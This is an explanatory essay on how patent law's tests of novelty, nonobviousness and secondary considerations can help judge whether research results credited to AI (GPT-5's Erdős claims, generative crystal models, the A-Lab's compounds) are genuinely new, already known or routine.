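# Patent law's secondary considerations as evidence that AI research results are genuinely new

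## How patent law separates a new result from an obvious one

Secondary considerations are circumstantial evidence that patent courts use to decide whether an invention was a real advance or an obvious next step. They mostly concern the invention's history, such as how long people in the field had wanted it, who had tried and failed to make it, and whether it surprised experts. American courts have relied on facts like these since the nineteenth century, because many inventions combine known parts, and a judge who sees the finished invention can easily underrate the work behind it. Scientists now have a similar problem in judging research results that laboratories and companies credit to artificial intelligence (AI).

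In October 2025, for example, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that its GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems and marks them "open" if he personally knows of no solution, replied that GPT-5 had found papers in which mathematicians had already solved them.

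A claim of this kind can fail in four ways. The result may be wrong, as critics said of compounds that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported in 2023. It may be right but already known, which was Bloom's complaint. It may be right and new but routine, so that any competent specialist applying the standard methods would have reached it. Or it may be right, new and difficult, but people, not the AI system, supplied the decisive ideas. Mathematicians can now rule out most errors by writing a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, but a proof that passes may still be old, routine or largely human work.

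Patent law is most useful for distinguishing results that are already known from those that are new but routine. It has a separate test for each, whereas everyday use of the word "new" blurs the distinction.

### Novelty and nonobviousness

Section 102 of the patent statute (Title 35 of the United States Code) sets a narrow requirement for novelty. Karshtedt (2021), in *Nonobviousness*, calls novelty a relatively tractable, rule-like question of whether any single piece of prior art, such as an earlier patent or a journal article, discloses every element of the claimed invention. If one document does, the claim fails. If the elements are spread across two documents, the invention counts as novel, even if combining them is easy.

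Nonobviousness, which European patent law calls inventive step, covers that remaining case. Section 103 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code, *Conditions for patentability; non-obvious subject matter*, bars a patent, even when no earlier source discloses the identical invention, if "the claimed invention as a whole would have been obvious" to a person with ordinary skill in the field. As Karshtedt complains, the section defines obviousness with the word "obvious". It also doesn't specify how much an invention must differ from earlier work.

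His example is the "slide to unlock" feature on Apple's iPhone. When Apple sued Samsung over it, Samsung produced two earlier devices. One was a mobile phone whose owner unlocked the touchscreen with a sweep of the finger, but without the on-screen image that Apple's patent required. The other was a wall-mounted air-conditioning unit with a graphical slider for switching it on. Samsung could not show a lack of novelty because neither device had every element of the patented feature. The two together did, so the dispute was over whether a phone designer would have thought to combine them. A jury sided with Apple, and a panel of the appeals court sided with Samsung. In 2016 the full court sided with Apple, reasoning that someone looking for an intuitive way to unlock a phone would not have turned to an air conditioner's wall controller. Judges reached opposite conclusions about the same two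 devices, which rarely happens when the question is whether one document contains a given list of elements.

Courts applied the second requirement before Congress wrote it into the statute. In *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood* (1851), the Supreme Court considered a patent on doorknobs made of clay or porcelain. People had used both materials for centuries, and metal and wooden knobs of the same construction already existed, but nobody had made such a knob in clay. The inventors said theirs were cheaper and better. The Court still struck the patent down because it considered the knobs the work of a skilful mechanic, not an inventor. For the next hundred years, judges asked whether a patent showed "invention", a word they never managed to define, until Congress replaced it with the test of nonobviousness in the Patent Act of 1952.

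### Prior art and the person of ordinary skill

Both tests compare the invention with the prior art, meaning everything publicly known before the relevant date. For current American applications that date is the effective filing date; under the 1952 Act it was the time of the invention. For obviousness, prior art includes work in the inventor's own field and work elsewhere that bears on the problem the inventor faced, according to Klarquist's *Obviousness (Sec. 103)*, a law firm's digest of the cases. A document counts even if nobody in the field had read it.

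The law judges obviousness against this material from the viewpoint of an imaginary practitioner, the person of ordinary skill in the art. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) tells its examiners in *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024) that the law presumes this person knew the relevant art at the relevant time. To decide how skilled the person is, an examiner or court can consider the kinds of problems that arise in the field, how earlier workers solved them, how fast the field moves, how sophisticated its technology is and how much education its active workers have. The person is no genius, though the Supreme Court said in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007) that ordinary skill includes ordinary creativity.

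Patent law judges obviousness by imagining a practitioner who knows every relevant paper but has only average ability to use them. No real chemist or mathematician is like that, but the fiction helps separate two arguments that people in a dispute tend to confuse. The argument that someone did not know about a paper carries no weight, because the imaginary practitioner knows it, but the argument that nobody of ordinary ability would have combined those papers can win the case.

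### *Graham v. John Deere* and its four inquiries

American courts still follow the method set out in *Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court's first reading of section 103. A court determines the scope and content of the prior art, the differences between that art and the claim, and the level of ordinary skill in the field, then uses these findings to decide whether the invention was obvious. The justices added that commercial success, "long felt but unsolved needs, failure of others, etc." might throw light on how the invention came about. They called these facts secondary considerations and said only that they "may have relevancy". Later judges gave them a higher status. In *Mintz v. Dietz & Watson* (2012), a case about meat casings, the Federal Circuit treated objective evidence of nonobviousness, also commonly called "objective indicia", as one of four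 factual inquiries.

In 1966 the Court considered two inventions. One was William Graham's spring clamp for ploughs, which let the shank ride up over a buried rock without breaking. His earlier patent had the shank above a hinge plate, and the new one put it below. Graham's lawyers argued that the new position let the shank flex along its whole length and so absorb the shock. The justices noted that nobody had mentioned flexing to the Patent Office, and that Graham's own expert did not think it a great factor. In any case, they held, a person of ordinary skill who wanted more flex would have seen at once that the shank and plate should change places. An older clamp, which the examiner had not seen, already contained every element and worked in the same way.

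The other invention better illustrates circumstantial evidence. Cook Chemical, an insecticide maker, owned a patent on a pump sprayer with a hold-down cap. A factory could screw the whole unit onto a bottle on the filling line, and it would not leak on the way to the shop. The company could point out that the industry had struggled with the problem for years, that the sprayer manufacturer Calmar had worked on it without full success, and that the new device sold widely as soon as it appeared. Two lower courts accepted this argument and upheld the patent.

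The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts. To get the patent, Cook Chemical's inventor, Baxter Scoggin, had narrowed his claims to a small gap beneath the cap and a rib-shaped seal in place of a gasket. A patent granted to Livingstone in 1953 for the covers of pouring spouts already showed both. The Court therefore held that failures before 1953 were "wholly irrelevant". It also did not matter that nobody had looked up Livingstone's patent, since an ordinary patent search would have found it. The need and the failures were real, but the solution was already public when Scoggin reached it.

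### The usual secondary considerations

The list has grown since. Lavenue, Weirich and Coverstone (2025), in *Secondary Considerations in Patent Validity Challenges*, count fourteen kinds that courts and the USPTO recognise, several of them overlapping. These are the common ones:

- Long-felt need: practitioners had recognised a want over time, nothing earlier had met it, and the invention does.
- Failure of others: other competent people tried to reach the same result and did not.
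- Unexpected results: a measured outcome differs from what practitioners would have predicted from the closest prior art.
- Scepticism: experts doubted beforehand that the thing would work.
- Industry praise: people in the trade, including rivals, admired it or gave it awards.
- Copying: competitors imitated it instead of using what they already had.
- Licensing: other firms paid for permission to use it.
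- Commercial success: customers bought it in quantity.

Nearly all of this evidence favours the patent owner. An exception is simultaneous invention. If several parties independently reach the same result at about the same time, that suggests the result was obvious. The evidence counts only if it is linked to the invention itself, a link lawyers call a nexus. Sales that a firm owes to clever advertising, for example, don't show that its invention was non-obvious.

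The four market items have only rough equivalents in research, such as citations and prizes. Unmet need, failed attempts, surprising results and expert doubt carry over more easily, because scientists record them in lists of open problems, accounts of abandoned attempts, predictions and sceptical reviews.

### Why courts admit such evidence

Part of the reason is that judges have limited technical knowledge. In *Graham* the justices observed that these questions concern economics and motives, which suit a court better than highly technical facts, and they quoted Justice Felix Frankfurter's view that the judiciary is "most ill-fitted" for technological duties. A judge who cannot follow the chemistry of a rubber compound can still understand that dentists searched for one. The Supreme Court had relied on this kind of evidence ninety years earlier, in *Smith v. Goodyear Dental Vulcanite* (1876),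 when it upheld a patent on a way of setting false teeth. Dentists knew the properties of vulcanite, a hardened rubber, and had discussed the problem at length, in person and in their journals, but had not seen that vulcanite would solve it.

The other reason, and the one modern judges stress, is hindsight. By the time a court looks at a patent, the solution is familiar and the path to it looks short, an effect that the legal scholar Gregory Mandel has confirmed in experiments. Built In's *Business Wins Can Boost Patent Prospects* recounts that the judges in *Mintz* compared deciding obviousness to walking a tightrope blindfolded, with objective evidence as the safety net. Finnegan (2014), the law firm where Lavenue and colleagues practise, quotes another Federal Circuit case that describes the danger more exactly. A fact-finder gets a hunch that the invention was obvious and then builds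 "a selective version of the facts that confirms that hunch". The court therefore forbids reaching a conclusion before considering the objective evidence.

The argument works best for evidence that dates from before the invention. A record of failed attempts shows what the problem looked like to people who did not have the answer. Sales figures come later, and a court has to reason backwards from them: the product sold well, so the demand must have been there, so rivals had a motive to meet it, so their not having done so suggests that it was hard. Karshtedt would reorganise the whole inquiry around this difference. He would drop the ranking of evidence into primary and secondary and ask whether each item arose independently of the invention, usually before the filing date, or in response to it. The Federal Circuit has moved some way in this direction. Patently-O (2024), a patent-law blog,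 reports a ruling in which the court said that the criteria for giving weight differ from one consideration to another. Praise, copying and licensing may show what competitors thought even before a product reaches the market, the judges explained, while commercial success and long-felt need may depend more on reactions over a longer period afterwards. (That is a strange thing to say of long-felt need, which by definition starts before the invention.)

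The weight this evidence should get is less clear. In the slide-to-unlock case, the full court called Apple's objective evidence "particularly strong" because the feature had solved the old problem of phones dialling by accident in a pocket, Samsung had copied it, and it had helped to sell iPhones. But the court read the rest of the record as favouring Apple too, and Karshtedt points out that the judges gave little guidance for cases where the objective evidence and the rest of the record conflict. Some Federal Circuit opinions treat secondary considerations as rebuttal, after a challenger has made a case for obviousness, and others as part of the inquiry from the start.

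### Who decides

Examiners at the USPTO decide first. They search the prior art, reject claims that look obvious and explain why. The applicant may answer with evidence of a long-felt need, the failure of others or unexpected results. Examiners must consider that evidence, but no single piece of it settles the question. The justices in *Graham* thought examiners had to do most of the screening, but recognized how hard that would be for an office that then received nearly 100,000 applications a year and had a backlog of more than 200,000.

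A challenger can ask the Patent Trial and Appeal Board (PTAB), a tribunal of administrative judges inside the USPTO, to cancel a granted patent through inter partes review. The board works mainly from written technical records, and the challenger must show that the claim is more likely than not unpatentable. In a federal district court, a judge or jury hears live witnesses, and the challenger must meet the heavier burden of proving obviousness by clear and convincing evidence. Lavenue and colleagues note that patent owners often do better there with the human story of an invention. Appeals from both go to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which has exclusive jurisdiction over patent appeals and treats obviousness as a question of law based on findings of fact. The Supreme Court only occasionally takes a case.

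### What a patent is for

Patent law tests for obviousness to decide whether an invention should earn a reward, a purpose that science does not share. *Graham* traces the idea of the patent as a reward to Thomas Jefferson, who helped run the first American patent board and regarded the patent as an inducement to bring forth new knowledge, not as the inventor's natural right. The public provides the reward by giving up free use of the invention for a time. If the advance would have come along anyway, the public gets nothing in return, which is the economic case for refusing patents on obvious things. The decision is therefore yes or no, for a particular written claim measured against the art on a particular date, and a court can reverse it years later.

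A scientific claim earns credit and belief by degrees, with no office to grant it and no appeals court to have the last word. A new but routine result, such as a table of dull measurements, can be very useful, and publishing it does harm only when somebody presents it as a breakthrough. Scientists also care how a result was produced, which patent law deliberately ignores. Section 103 ends by providing that the manner in which an invention was made cannot defeat a patent, and according to the drafters' note to the 1952 Act, it doesn't matter whether the invention came from long toil or a flash of genius. Disputes over an AI result are often about how it came about and how much of it came from the AI system.

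So the legal tests cannot be applied to research unchanged. The circumstantial evidence might still be useful, because it concerns what people knew, wanted, tried and expected before a result appeared, and those facts matter as much to a referee as to a judge. Can such evidence settle whether a result credited to AI is new, whether it was hard to reach, and whether the AI system reached it?

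## Recombination: when known parts make a new result

A common objection to results credited to AI is that the system only recombined existing work. A result is a recombination when each of its elements, taken separately, was already in the prior art and only the way they fit together is new. The elements may be the parts of a machine, the atoms and structure of a crystal, or the lemmas and techniques of a proof. A recombination therefore passes the test of novelty unless some earlier source contains the same arrangement. The objection is really about obviousness, and it depends on an argument that people rarely write out:

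1. Every element of the result was already known.
2. If every element was already known, a competent specialist could have put them together.
3. A result that a competent specialist could have produced is not a real advance.
4. Therefore the result is not a real advance.

The claim that the elements were known is usually true, but it proves little, because almost any result can be broken down into known elements. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026), a set of 68 open problems for testing AI systems, accepts a solution only as a Lean proof that uses no axioms beyond the language's three standard ones. Every proof that passes is an arrangement of those axioms and Lean's rules of inference. In this sense, the proof of a famous conjecture is as much a recombination as the proof of a homework exercise. The claim that routine work is not a real advance is close to a definition,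 and patent law has agreed with it since *Hotchkiss*, a case about clay doorknobs. The argument also assumes that a combination of known parts is easy, which American courts have refused to accept as a general rule.

### A pedal and a battery

The leading case is *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007). Steven Engelgau had patented an accelerator pedal that slid forward and back to suit the driver and had an electronic sensor on a fixed pivot. An earlier patent, known as Asano, already described a sliding pedal with a fixed pivot, but the Patent Office had not considered it when it approved Engelgau's claim. Sensors that fitted many kinds of pedal were available off the shelf, and Chevrolet had put them in trucks in 1994. Another patent explained that the sensor should sit on a fixed part of the pedal assembly, to keep its wires from chafing. Engines with computer-controlled throttles were becoming standard,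 so pedal makers had a strong reason to add sensors.

The Federal Circuit had sided with Teleflex, which held the licence to Engelgau's patent, because the trial judge had not identified a specific motive for attaching a sensor to the Asano pedal. The Supreme Court found this too rigid. It held that combining familiar elements by known methods is likely to be obvious when the combination "does no more than yield predictable results". One of its examples was a paving machine with a radiant-heat burner attached, where each part worked just as it did alone. The Court also held that trying known solutions takes only ordinary skill when the need is pressing and practitioners know of a limited set of options with predictable results.

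Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote the opinion, also warned that a challenger does not prove an invention obvious merely by showing that each element was known. It can be important to find a reason someone would have combined the elements that way, because discoveries are nearly always "combinations of what, in some sense, is already known".

The best-known combination to survive an obviousness challenge is the battery in the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Adams* (1966), a companion case to *Graham*. After several years of experiments at home, Adams made a battery with one electrode of magnesium, one of cuprous chloride (a copper compound), and plain or salt water between them. Battery makers knew both materials. The government, which had used the battery for years without paying him, argued that Adams had substituted known materials for the zinc and silver chloride in an old design.

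The justices answered that the new battery would have behaved like the old ones if the swaps had been equivalent. But it held a nearly constant voltage however fast the user drew current, and it worked at temperatures from -65 to 200 degrees Fahrenheit. The earlier literature would also have discouraged people from trying it. Specialists thought a battery was impractical if it heated up in normal use and kept reacting when nobody was drawing current, as this one did. Water-activated batteries had succeeded only with electrolytes that were bad for magnesium. One old patent listed magnesium together with cuprous chloride, but when Adams's expert tried to build that battery, he got a fire and then an explosion. Scientists from the Army Signal Corps watched demonstrations of the Adams battery and tested it themselves, but did not believe it was workable. The Corps changed its mind in November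 1943, almost two years after Adams had approached the Army.

The justices contrasted the battery with a quick-drying printing ink from a 1945 case. The ink's inventor needed a solvent that evaporated fast when heated, and picked one from a list of solvents and their boiling points. The solvent merely carried the ink, and its behavior was predictable from the list. The battery's parts acted on one another, and nobody had foreseen the outcome.

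A critic who shows that an AI result has known parts still needs to show that a specialist had a reason to combine them and could have predicted what the combination would do.

### Distance between fields, and the number of combinations

Courts answer such questions case by case and partly by common sense, which hindsight easily distorts. Some legal scholars have therefore proposed a measurement based on their network theory of patentability. The theory treats invention as a search through existing knowledge, in which combining fields that are rarely combined is harder and fails more often than combining closely related ones. The Patent Office labels each patent with the technologies it uses, so anyone can calculate how often two labels had appeared together before a given date. An invention's score is the figure for its least common pair. Google's patent on a networked thermostat, for example,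 had labels for air conditioning, for controlling non-electrical quantities such as temperature, and for digital communication. Fewer than seven in a thousand earlier patents with the control label also had the communication label, which counted in favour of the thermostat's patentability.

The scores agree loosely with past decisions. Examiners issued obviousness rejections 21% less often than chance would predict for applications with unusual combinations, and 9% more often for those with common ones. Among patents that reached the Federal Circuit, the judges found all ten of the patents with the most familiar combinations obvious, and found seven of the ten with the least familiar combinations not obvious.

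Adams's battery shows the main weakness of the measure. All its parts came from battery-making, a crowded, 150-year-old field, so it would probably score as a close combination. But specialists may have good reasons to avoid a close combination, which makes it hard to reach, and a distant one can be easy if somebody has already worked out how to connect the two fields. The theory's proponents accept this and would use the score only as a presumption that other evidence can rebut. They also assume that reaching across fields takes a lot of effort, which is less certain for an AI system that has processed text from all of them.

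Economists studying growth came to a similar view of discovery. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, models new ideas as reconfigured old ones, much as an agricultural research station cross-pollinates existing plants to get better varieties. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of ideas, from 4,950 pairs for 100 ideas to 499,500 for 1,000. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on the model, explains that at first a society has the resources to investigate every combination, so the supply of ideas limits the pace. Later there are more combinations than it has the resources to investigate. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to turn an abundance of possible ideas into usable ones.

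This is another reason to doubt that a result made from known parts was easy to reach. Any specialist might manage each combination, but somebody still has to pick the one worth trying. *KSR* is consistent with this, since the Court spoke of a finite number of predictable options. The ink maker had a short list that gave boiling points. A chemist looking for a new four-element compound has more than a trillion possible compositions, or about ten billion after simple chemical rules remove the implausible ones, according to an estimate cited in *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (Negishi and Walsh, 2026).

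### Sorting AI-generated crystals

Crystals are a good place to measure recombination because chemists have a standard method for recombining known parts. In elemental substitution, they design a new crystal by replacing the atoms in a known structure with chemically similar ones. This is about as close as materials science comes to combining familiar elements by a known method. Negishi and Walsh asked how many of the crystals that generative AI models propose could also be designed this way.

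They took five models trained on MP20, a public dataset of stable or nearly stable crystals with at most 20 atoms in the smallest repeating unit. One was Microsoft's MatterGen, and the novelty of its best-known compound is disputed. They generated 10,000 crystals with each model and sorted them as follows.

1. They discarded crystals with chemically implausible compositions. They then relaxed the rest, which means letting the atoms settle into a nearby low-energy position, with a machine-learned model of the forces between atoms. They kept a crystal if its energy was no more than 0.1 electronvolts per atom above that of the most stable known alternatives.
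2. They compared each remaining crystal with every crystal in the training data. A match, within set tolerances, was a *duplicate*.
3. For the others they searched the training data for crystals with the same structure, whatever elements it contained. One search compared the shape of the repeating unit and the positions of the atoms, and another compared symmetry.
4. They ranked these relatives by how similar the exchanged elements would be, and kept the best three from each search.
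5. They swapped the elements, relaxed the resulting crystals and compared them with the AI-generated one. If any matched, the crystal was *substituted*. If none did, it was *unmatched*.

The ranking in step 4 uses a list of 103 elements, ordered so that those which often replace each other in known crystals stand close together. If *s*(*x*) is the position of element *x* in the list, the cost of turning a training crystal *T* into a generated crystal *G* is

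*C*(*G*, *T*) = (1/*N*) Σ |*s*(*Gᵢ*) − *s*(*Tᵢ*)|,

the average distance between old and new elements over the *N* atoms in the repeating unit. Swapping gallium for aluminium, for instance, is cheap. For comparison, the researchers put MP20's test set, known crystals that the dataset keeps separate from the training data, through the same procedure.

| Crystals from | Unmatched (%) | Substituted (%) | Duplicate (%) |
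|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 18.9 | 60.6 | 20.5 |
| WyckoffTransformer | 13.7 | 59.7 | 26.6 |
| Chemeleon2 | 11.4 | 80.3 | 8.3 |
| Crystalite | 9.9 | 60.5 | 29.6 |
| DiffCSP++ | 8.3 | 63.0 | 28.7 |
| MP20 test set (known crystals) | 6.2 | 88.4 | 5.4 |

Between 81% and 92% of the models' crystals were duplicates or substitutions. The usual novelty check catches only the duplicates, so most of the crystals that would pass it were ones a chemist could have reached by swapping elements.

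In the last row, only 6.2% of the known crystals were unmatched, which Negishi and Walsh connect to the long practice of finding compounds by substitution. Dismissing MatterGen because four-fifths of its crystals repeat or rework known structures would therefore mean dismissing about 94% of the test set too. A rate of recombination is hard to interpret without the rate in human work for comparison, and MatterGen's share of unmatched crystals is three times the human one. The models do look worse on duplicates. Four of the five copied a training crystal between 20% and 30% of the time, compared with 5.4% for the test set, and a duplicate fails even the narrow test of novelty.

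The human base rate is rough, however, because the procedure ignores dates. A patent court would compare each crystal only with what chemists knew before it, but here a test crystal counts as substituted even if its relative in the training data came later. The unmatched share at the time of discovery was therefore probably higher than 6.2%.

The unmatched category also slightly overstates how new the models' crystals are. One of MatterGen's unmatched crystals was a known structure with a nickel atom missing, and another was two known structures stacked together. Older search programs, which add, delete and cross over atoms at random, might well have found both. MatterGen's lead over the other models comes partly from generating more low-symmetry crystals, where all five models had more unmatched results. None of its cubic crystals, the most symmetrical kind, were unmatched, although MP20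 contains fewer than 5% of the possible cubic arrangements. Negishi and Walsh suggest that the models learn how atoms typically surround one another and assemble these local patterns into new structures when training examples are plentiful, but tend to copy when examples are scarce. If that is right, even the unmatched crystals are recombinations of smaller pieces.

Chemeleon2's row is the most instructive because its developers had trained it to avoid duplicates. It produced far fewer of them, but additional substitutions made up most of the difference. *Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning* (Park and Walsh, 2025) describes rewarding the model for crystals that were stable, diverse, and different both from the training data and from one another. Without the reward for diversity, the model settled on nearly identical compositions with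 small changes in geometry. These still counted as unique and novel, which shows that trivial variations can easily satisfy a novelty requirement on its own.

*Adams* shows a further limit of the procedure. Silver and copper are neighbours in the list of elements, so replacing one with the other counts as the smallest possible change, yet the move from silver chloride to cuprous chloride was part of a battery that surprised the experts. Negishi and Walsh sort crystals by structure alone. This can show that a substituted crystal was easy to reach, but not whether its properties were predictable or whether anyone would have thought to pick it out of billions. They note that they did not test how efficiently the models search, where AI may have a clear advantage.

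### Comparing the models with simple methods

A person of ordinary skill would begin with the methods chemists already have. Szymanski and Bartel (2025), in *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, compared two of these with four generative models. The cruder method put randomly chosen elements into 1,783 known types of structure and kept the combinations whose electric charges could balance. The other, ion exchange, started from stable compounds in the Materials Project, a public database, and used statistics from known crystals to replace some of their ions with likely substitutes. Each method supplied 500 materials that were not in the database, and the researchers used quantum-mechanical calculations to test which were stable.

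Ion exchange produced the highest share of stable candidates, at 9.2%. MatterGen reached 3.0%, the highest of the four models, and random combination 1.4%. Training MatterGen on a larger collection of crystals raised its rate to 5.4%. After the researchers screened every method's candidates for stability with a fast machine-learning filter, two of the other models, FTCP and CrystaLLM, reached 22.4% and 17.0%, ahead of ion exchange at 15.2%.

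Only the generative models produced structures outside the known types, since both simple methods start from known structures. Up to 8.2% of a model's materials were of this kind, and none of them was stable. But the four models produced only about 90 such structures in total, and at each model's overall success rate about two should have been stable, so finding none could be chance. Still, FTCP showed a similar pattern. When the researchers made it sample further from known materials, up to 95% of its output was new but no more than 1% was stable. The network theory assumes the same trade-off, in which more distant combinations fail more often.

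Szymanski and Bartel also used a stricter standard, counting a material as stable only if it was at least as stable as all its known competitors. Negishi and Walsh allowed a margin of 0.1 electronvolts per atom. Many of the unmatched crystals in the table might fail the stricter standard.

### Proofs

Mathematicians have no equivalent of the substitution test, because there is no agreed list of moves that count as routine. Adamczewski and Bloom chose open problems for their benchmark partly so that a model could not reproduce a published solution. They add that solving an open problem does not guarantee a new idea, since even a famously difficult one may be solved by a small change in existing methods that everybody had missed. They write that experts can need time and attention to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of existing work. Drawing on a remark by the mathematician Terence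 Tao about contamination, they describe a spectrum that runs from repeating a solution in the training data towards applying or recombining known techniques in ways that can amount to genuine research.

Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved were obscure, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Bloom, who corrected OpenAI's claim about the ten Erdős problems in 2025, makes an exception for three problems that had been famous in their fields and the subject of many papers, including the unit distance conjecture. An argument that specialists overlooked for decades may look like a small step to someone who has just read it, so a referee needs to know the problem's history as well as the proof.

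## Prior art: whether the result was already known

Whether a combination was hard to reach matters only if nobody had published it first. Under the USPTO's examining manual, unexpected results and commercial success are irrelevant when a single earlier source discloses the whole invention, a rule that goes back to *In re Wiggins* (1973). Most public embarrassments over AI discoveries have concerned prior art. Critics seldom had to argue that a result was routine, because they could point to an older paper, or to a known compound that explained the data just as well.

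Whether a result was already known depends first on how much the claimant says is new. In *Titanium Metals v. Banner* (1985), two inventors sought a patent on titanium alloyed with 0.6 to 0.9% nickel and 0.2 to 0.4% molybdenum, which they had found to resist corrosion in hot brine. A 1970 Russian article did not mention corrosion, but it contained a graph with a data point for an alloy of 0.75% nickel and 0.25% molybdenum. The Federal Circuit held that the alloy was already known. The inventors had discovered a new property of the alloy, but they had claimed the alloy itself, and one earlier example within the claimed range was enough to defeat that claim.

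Whether earlier work counts as prior art depends partly on where it was kept. In *In re Hall* (1986), the Federal Circuit held that a single doctoral thesis, catalogued and shelved in a university library in Freiburg, Germany, was prior art.

Scientists have no such fixed rules. A laboratory that calls a result new may mean that it is new to science, missing from a particular database, unknown to the expert who keeps a list, or absent from the system's training data.

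### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described the A-Lab, a set of robots at Berkeley that make ceramic powders with little human help. The robots weigh and mix the ingredients, heat them in furnaces, grind the product and measure it by X-ray diffraction, which gives a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes propose the first attempts. If less than half of the product is the intended compound, another algorithm works out which intermediate reactions went wrong and suggests different ingredients. The paper, whose title originally had "novel" in place of "inorganic", reported in November 2023 that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

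The team did look for prior art. They began with calculated crystals that the Materials Project marked "theoretical", meaning that the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of experimentally determined crystals, had no record of them. They then removed every composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in a collection of recipes extracted by computer from more than 24,000 publications. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 should be stable in air, and they chose their targets from those based on which ingredients were easy to get.

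Within days of the A-Lab paper's publication, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, wrote on X that its analysis had serious problems. Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, read his posts and suggested they examine the paper together. This led to *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which went through the A-Lab's samples one by one and concluded that none was a new material.

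### Why disorder makes an old material look new

Their main objection concerns how chemists and computers describe mixtures. Table salt is a regular grid of sodium and chlorine atoms. Melting it together with potassium chloride can replace any proportion of the sodium with potassium, at random positions, while the grid stays regular. Chemists call this a solid solution. A crystallographer records it by assigning each metal position a fraction, for example 75% sodium and 25% potassium.

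The usual quantum-mechanical calculations cannot handle a position that holds a fraction of an atom. So databases of calculated crystals contain only ordered versions, in which every position holds one definite element and the two metals alternate in a repeating pattern. An ordered version has a larger repeating unit or lower symmetry than the disordered mixture, so an automatic comparison treats it as a different crystal. The Materials Project may hold an ordered version, marked "theoretical", of a mixture that chemists have made for decades. A laboratory that tries to make the ordered version by mixing and heating the ingredients will often get the familiar mixture instead, with the intended composition and an X-ray pattern close to the predicted one.

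The A-Lab's Mg₃NiO₄ shows how to tell the difference. The database predicted an ordered arrangement of magnesium and nickel. That arrangement would produce extra X-ray peaks, including one near 21.1 degrees, and the measured pattern lacked them. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same structure as table salt and mix in all proportions, and chemists had studied the mixtures as catalysts for years. Their repeating units have edges of 4.214 and 4.1718 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A rule of thumb called Vegard's law estimates the edge of a mixture with a fraction *x* of nickel as

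*a*(*x*) = (1 − *x*) × 4.214 + *x* × 4.1718.

The structure file for the A-Lab's sample lists a unit-cell edge of 4.20311 ångströms, which gives *x* ≈ 0.26, or about one nickel atom for every three of magnesium. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the sample was an ordinary member of the known series. They add that someone might still make the ordered compound by another route. That compound would be new, because its ordering would distinguish it from the known series.

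In other samples, X-rays could hardly have distinguished the predicted compound from a known one. Five of the A-Lab's compounds combined lead and antimony with iron, indium, hafnium, tin or zirconium, and chemists had described disordered versions of all five in 1985 and 1986. Tin and antimony, neighbours in the periodic table, scatter X-rays almost equally, so the predicted ordered tin compound and the known disordered one have nearly identical patterns. The family includes Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used and that has been lost and rediscovered several times, "most recently by A-lab", according to the critics.

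The same analysis sorts the problems into four kinds, and several compounds had more than one problem. It covers the 36 compounds that the A-Lab paper had classed as full successes, but not seven partial successes.

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated X-ray pattern fitted the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
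| Nothing showed that the atoms were ordered, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The team identified the compound correctly, but others had already reported it | 3 |

Only one of the 36 had none of these problems. The poor fits concern whether the results were correct, and the last two rows concern whether they were new, but these questions are hard to separate here. For example, the A-Lab had aimed for KMn₃O₆ with ordered potassium, but the fit missed several strong peaks. A known compound, K₀.₃MnO₂, reproduced the main peaks. Chemists already knew that it forms when potassium permanganate breaks down above 800°C, and the A-Lab's recipe included heating to 1,000°C.

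Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World (2024) that the method suits molecules better than ceramics because changing a molecular compound's composition usually causes obvious changes in its packing and structure. A ceramic can take in a few foreign atoms and keep its structure, and an algorithm that doesn't expect this will count each variant as a discovery.

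Part of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. American patent law presumes novelty. Section 102 begins "A person shall be entitled to a patent unless", so the examiner must find the earlier source. Leeman and colleagues want the opposite rule for materials. They think anyone who reports a new material should test whether leftover ingredients, or any known compound that might form from the same ingredients, explain the measurements, and should claim novelty only if none does. Chemists already know so many inorganic compounds, they argue, that a search for confirming evidence will nearly always find some. The stricter rule also suits AI systems better than the patent rule does. A patent applicant pays fees for each patent and swears to be the inventor, which discourages careless claims a little, whereas a laboratory that tries hundreds of recipes in 17 days can produce claims faster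 than critics can check them.

### What "new" meant

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, responded in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. He granted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In their *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski and colleagues acknowledged that readers had misinterpreted the claims of novelty, and explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

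The team had also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and referees reviewed the work. They removed one of the 41 compounds, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. Of the other 40, the team confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive, because X-rays alone could not distinguish the target from other known compounds. The corrected paper reports 36 successes out of 57 targets. (These are not the same 36 compounds as in the critics' table, which included two that the team had made by reheating samples themselves.) The title now has "inorganic" instead of "novel", and the paper includes a passage on earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. The copy in PubMed Central, the public archive, still has a one-line summary at the top crediting the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

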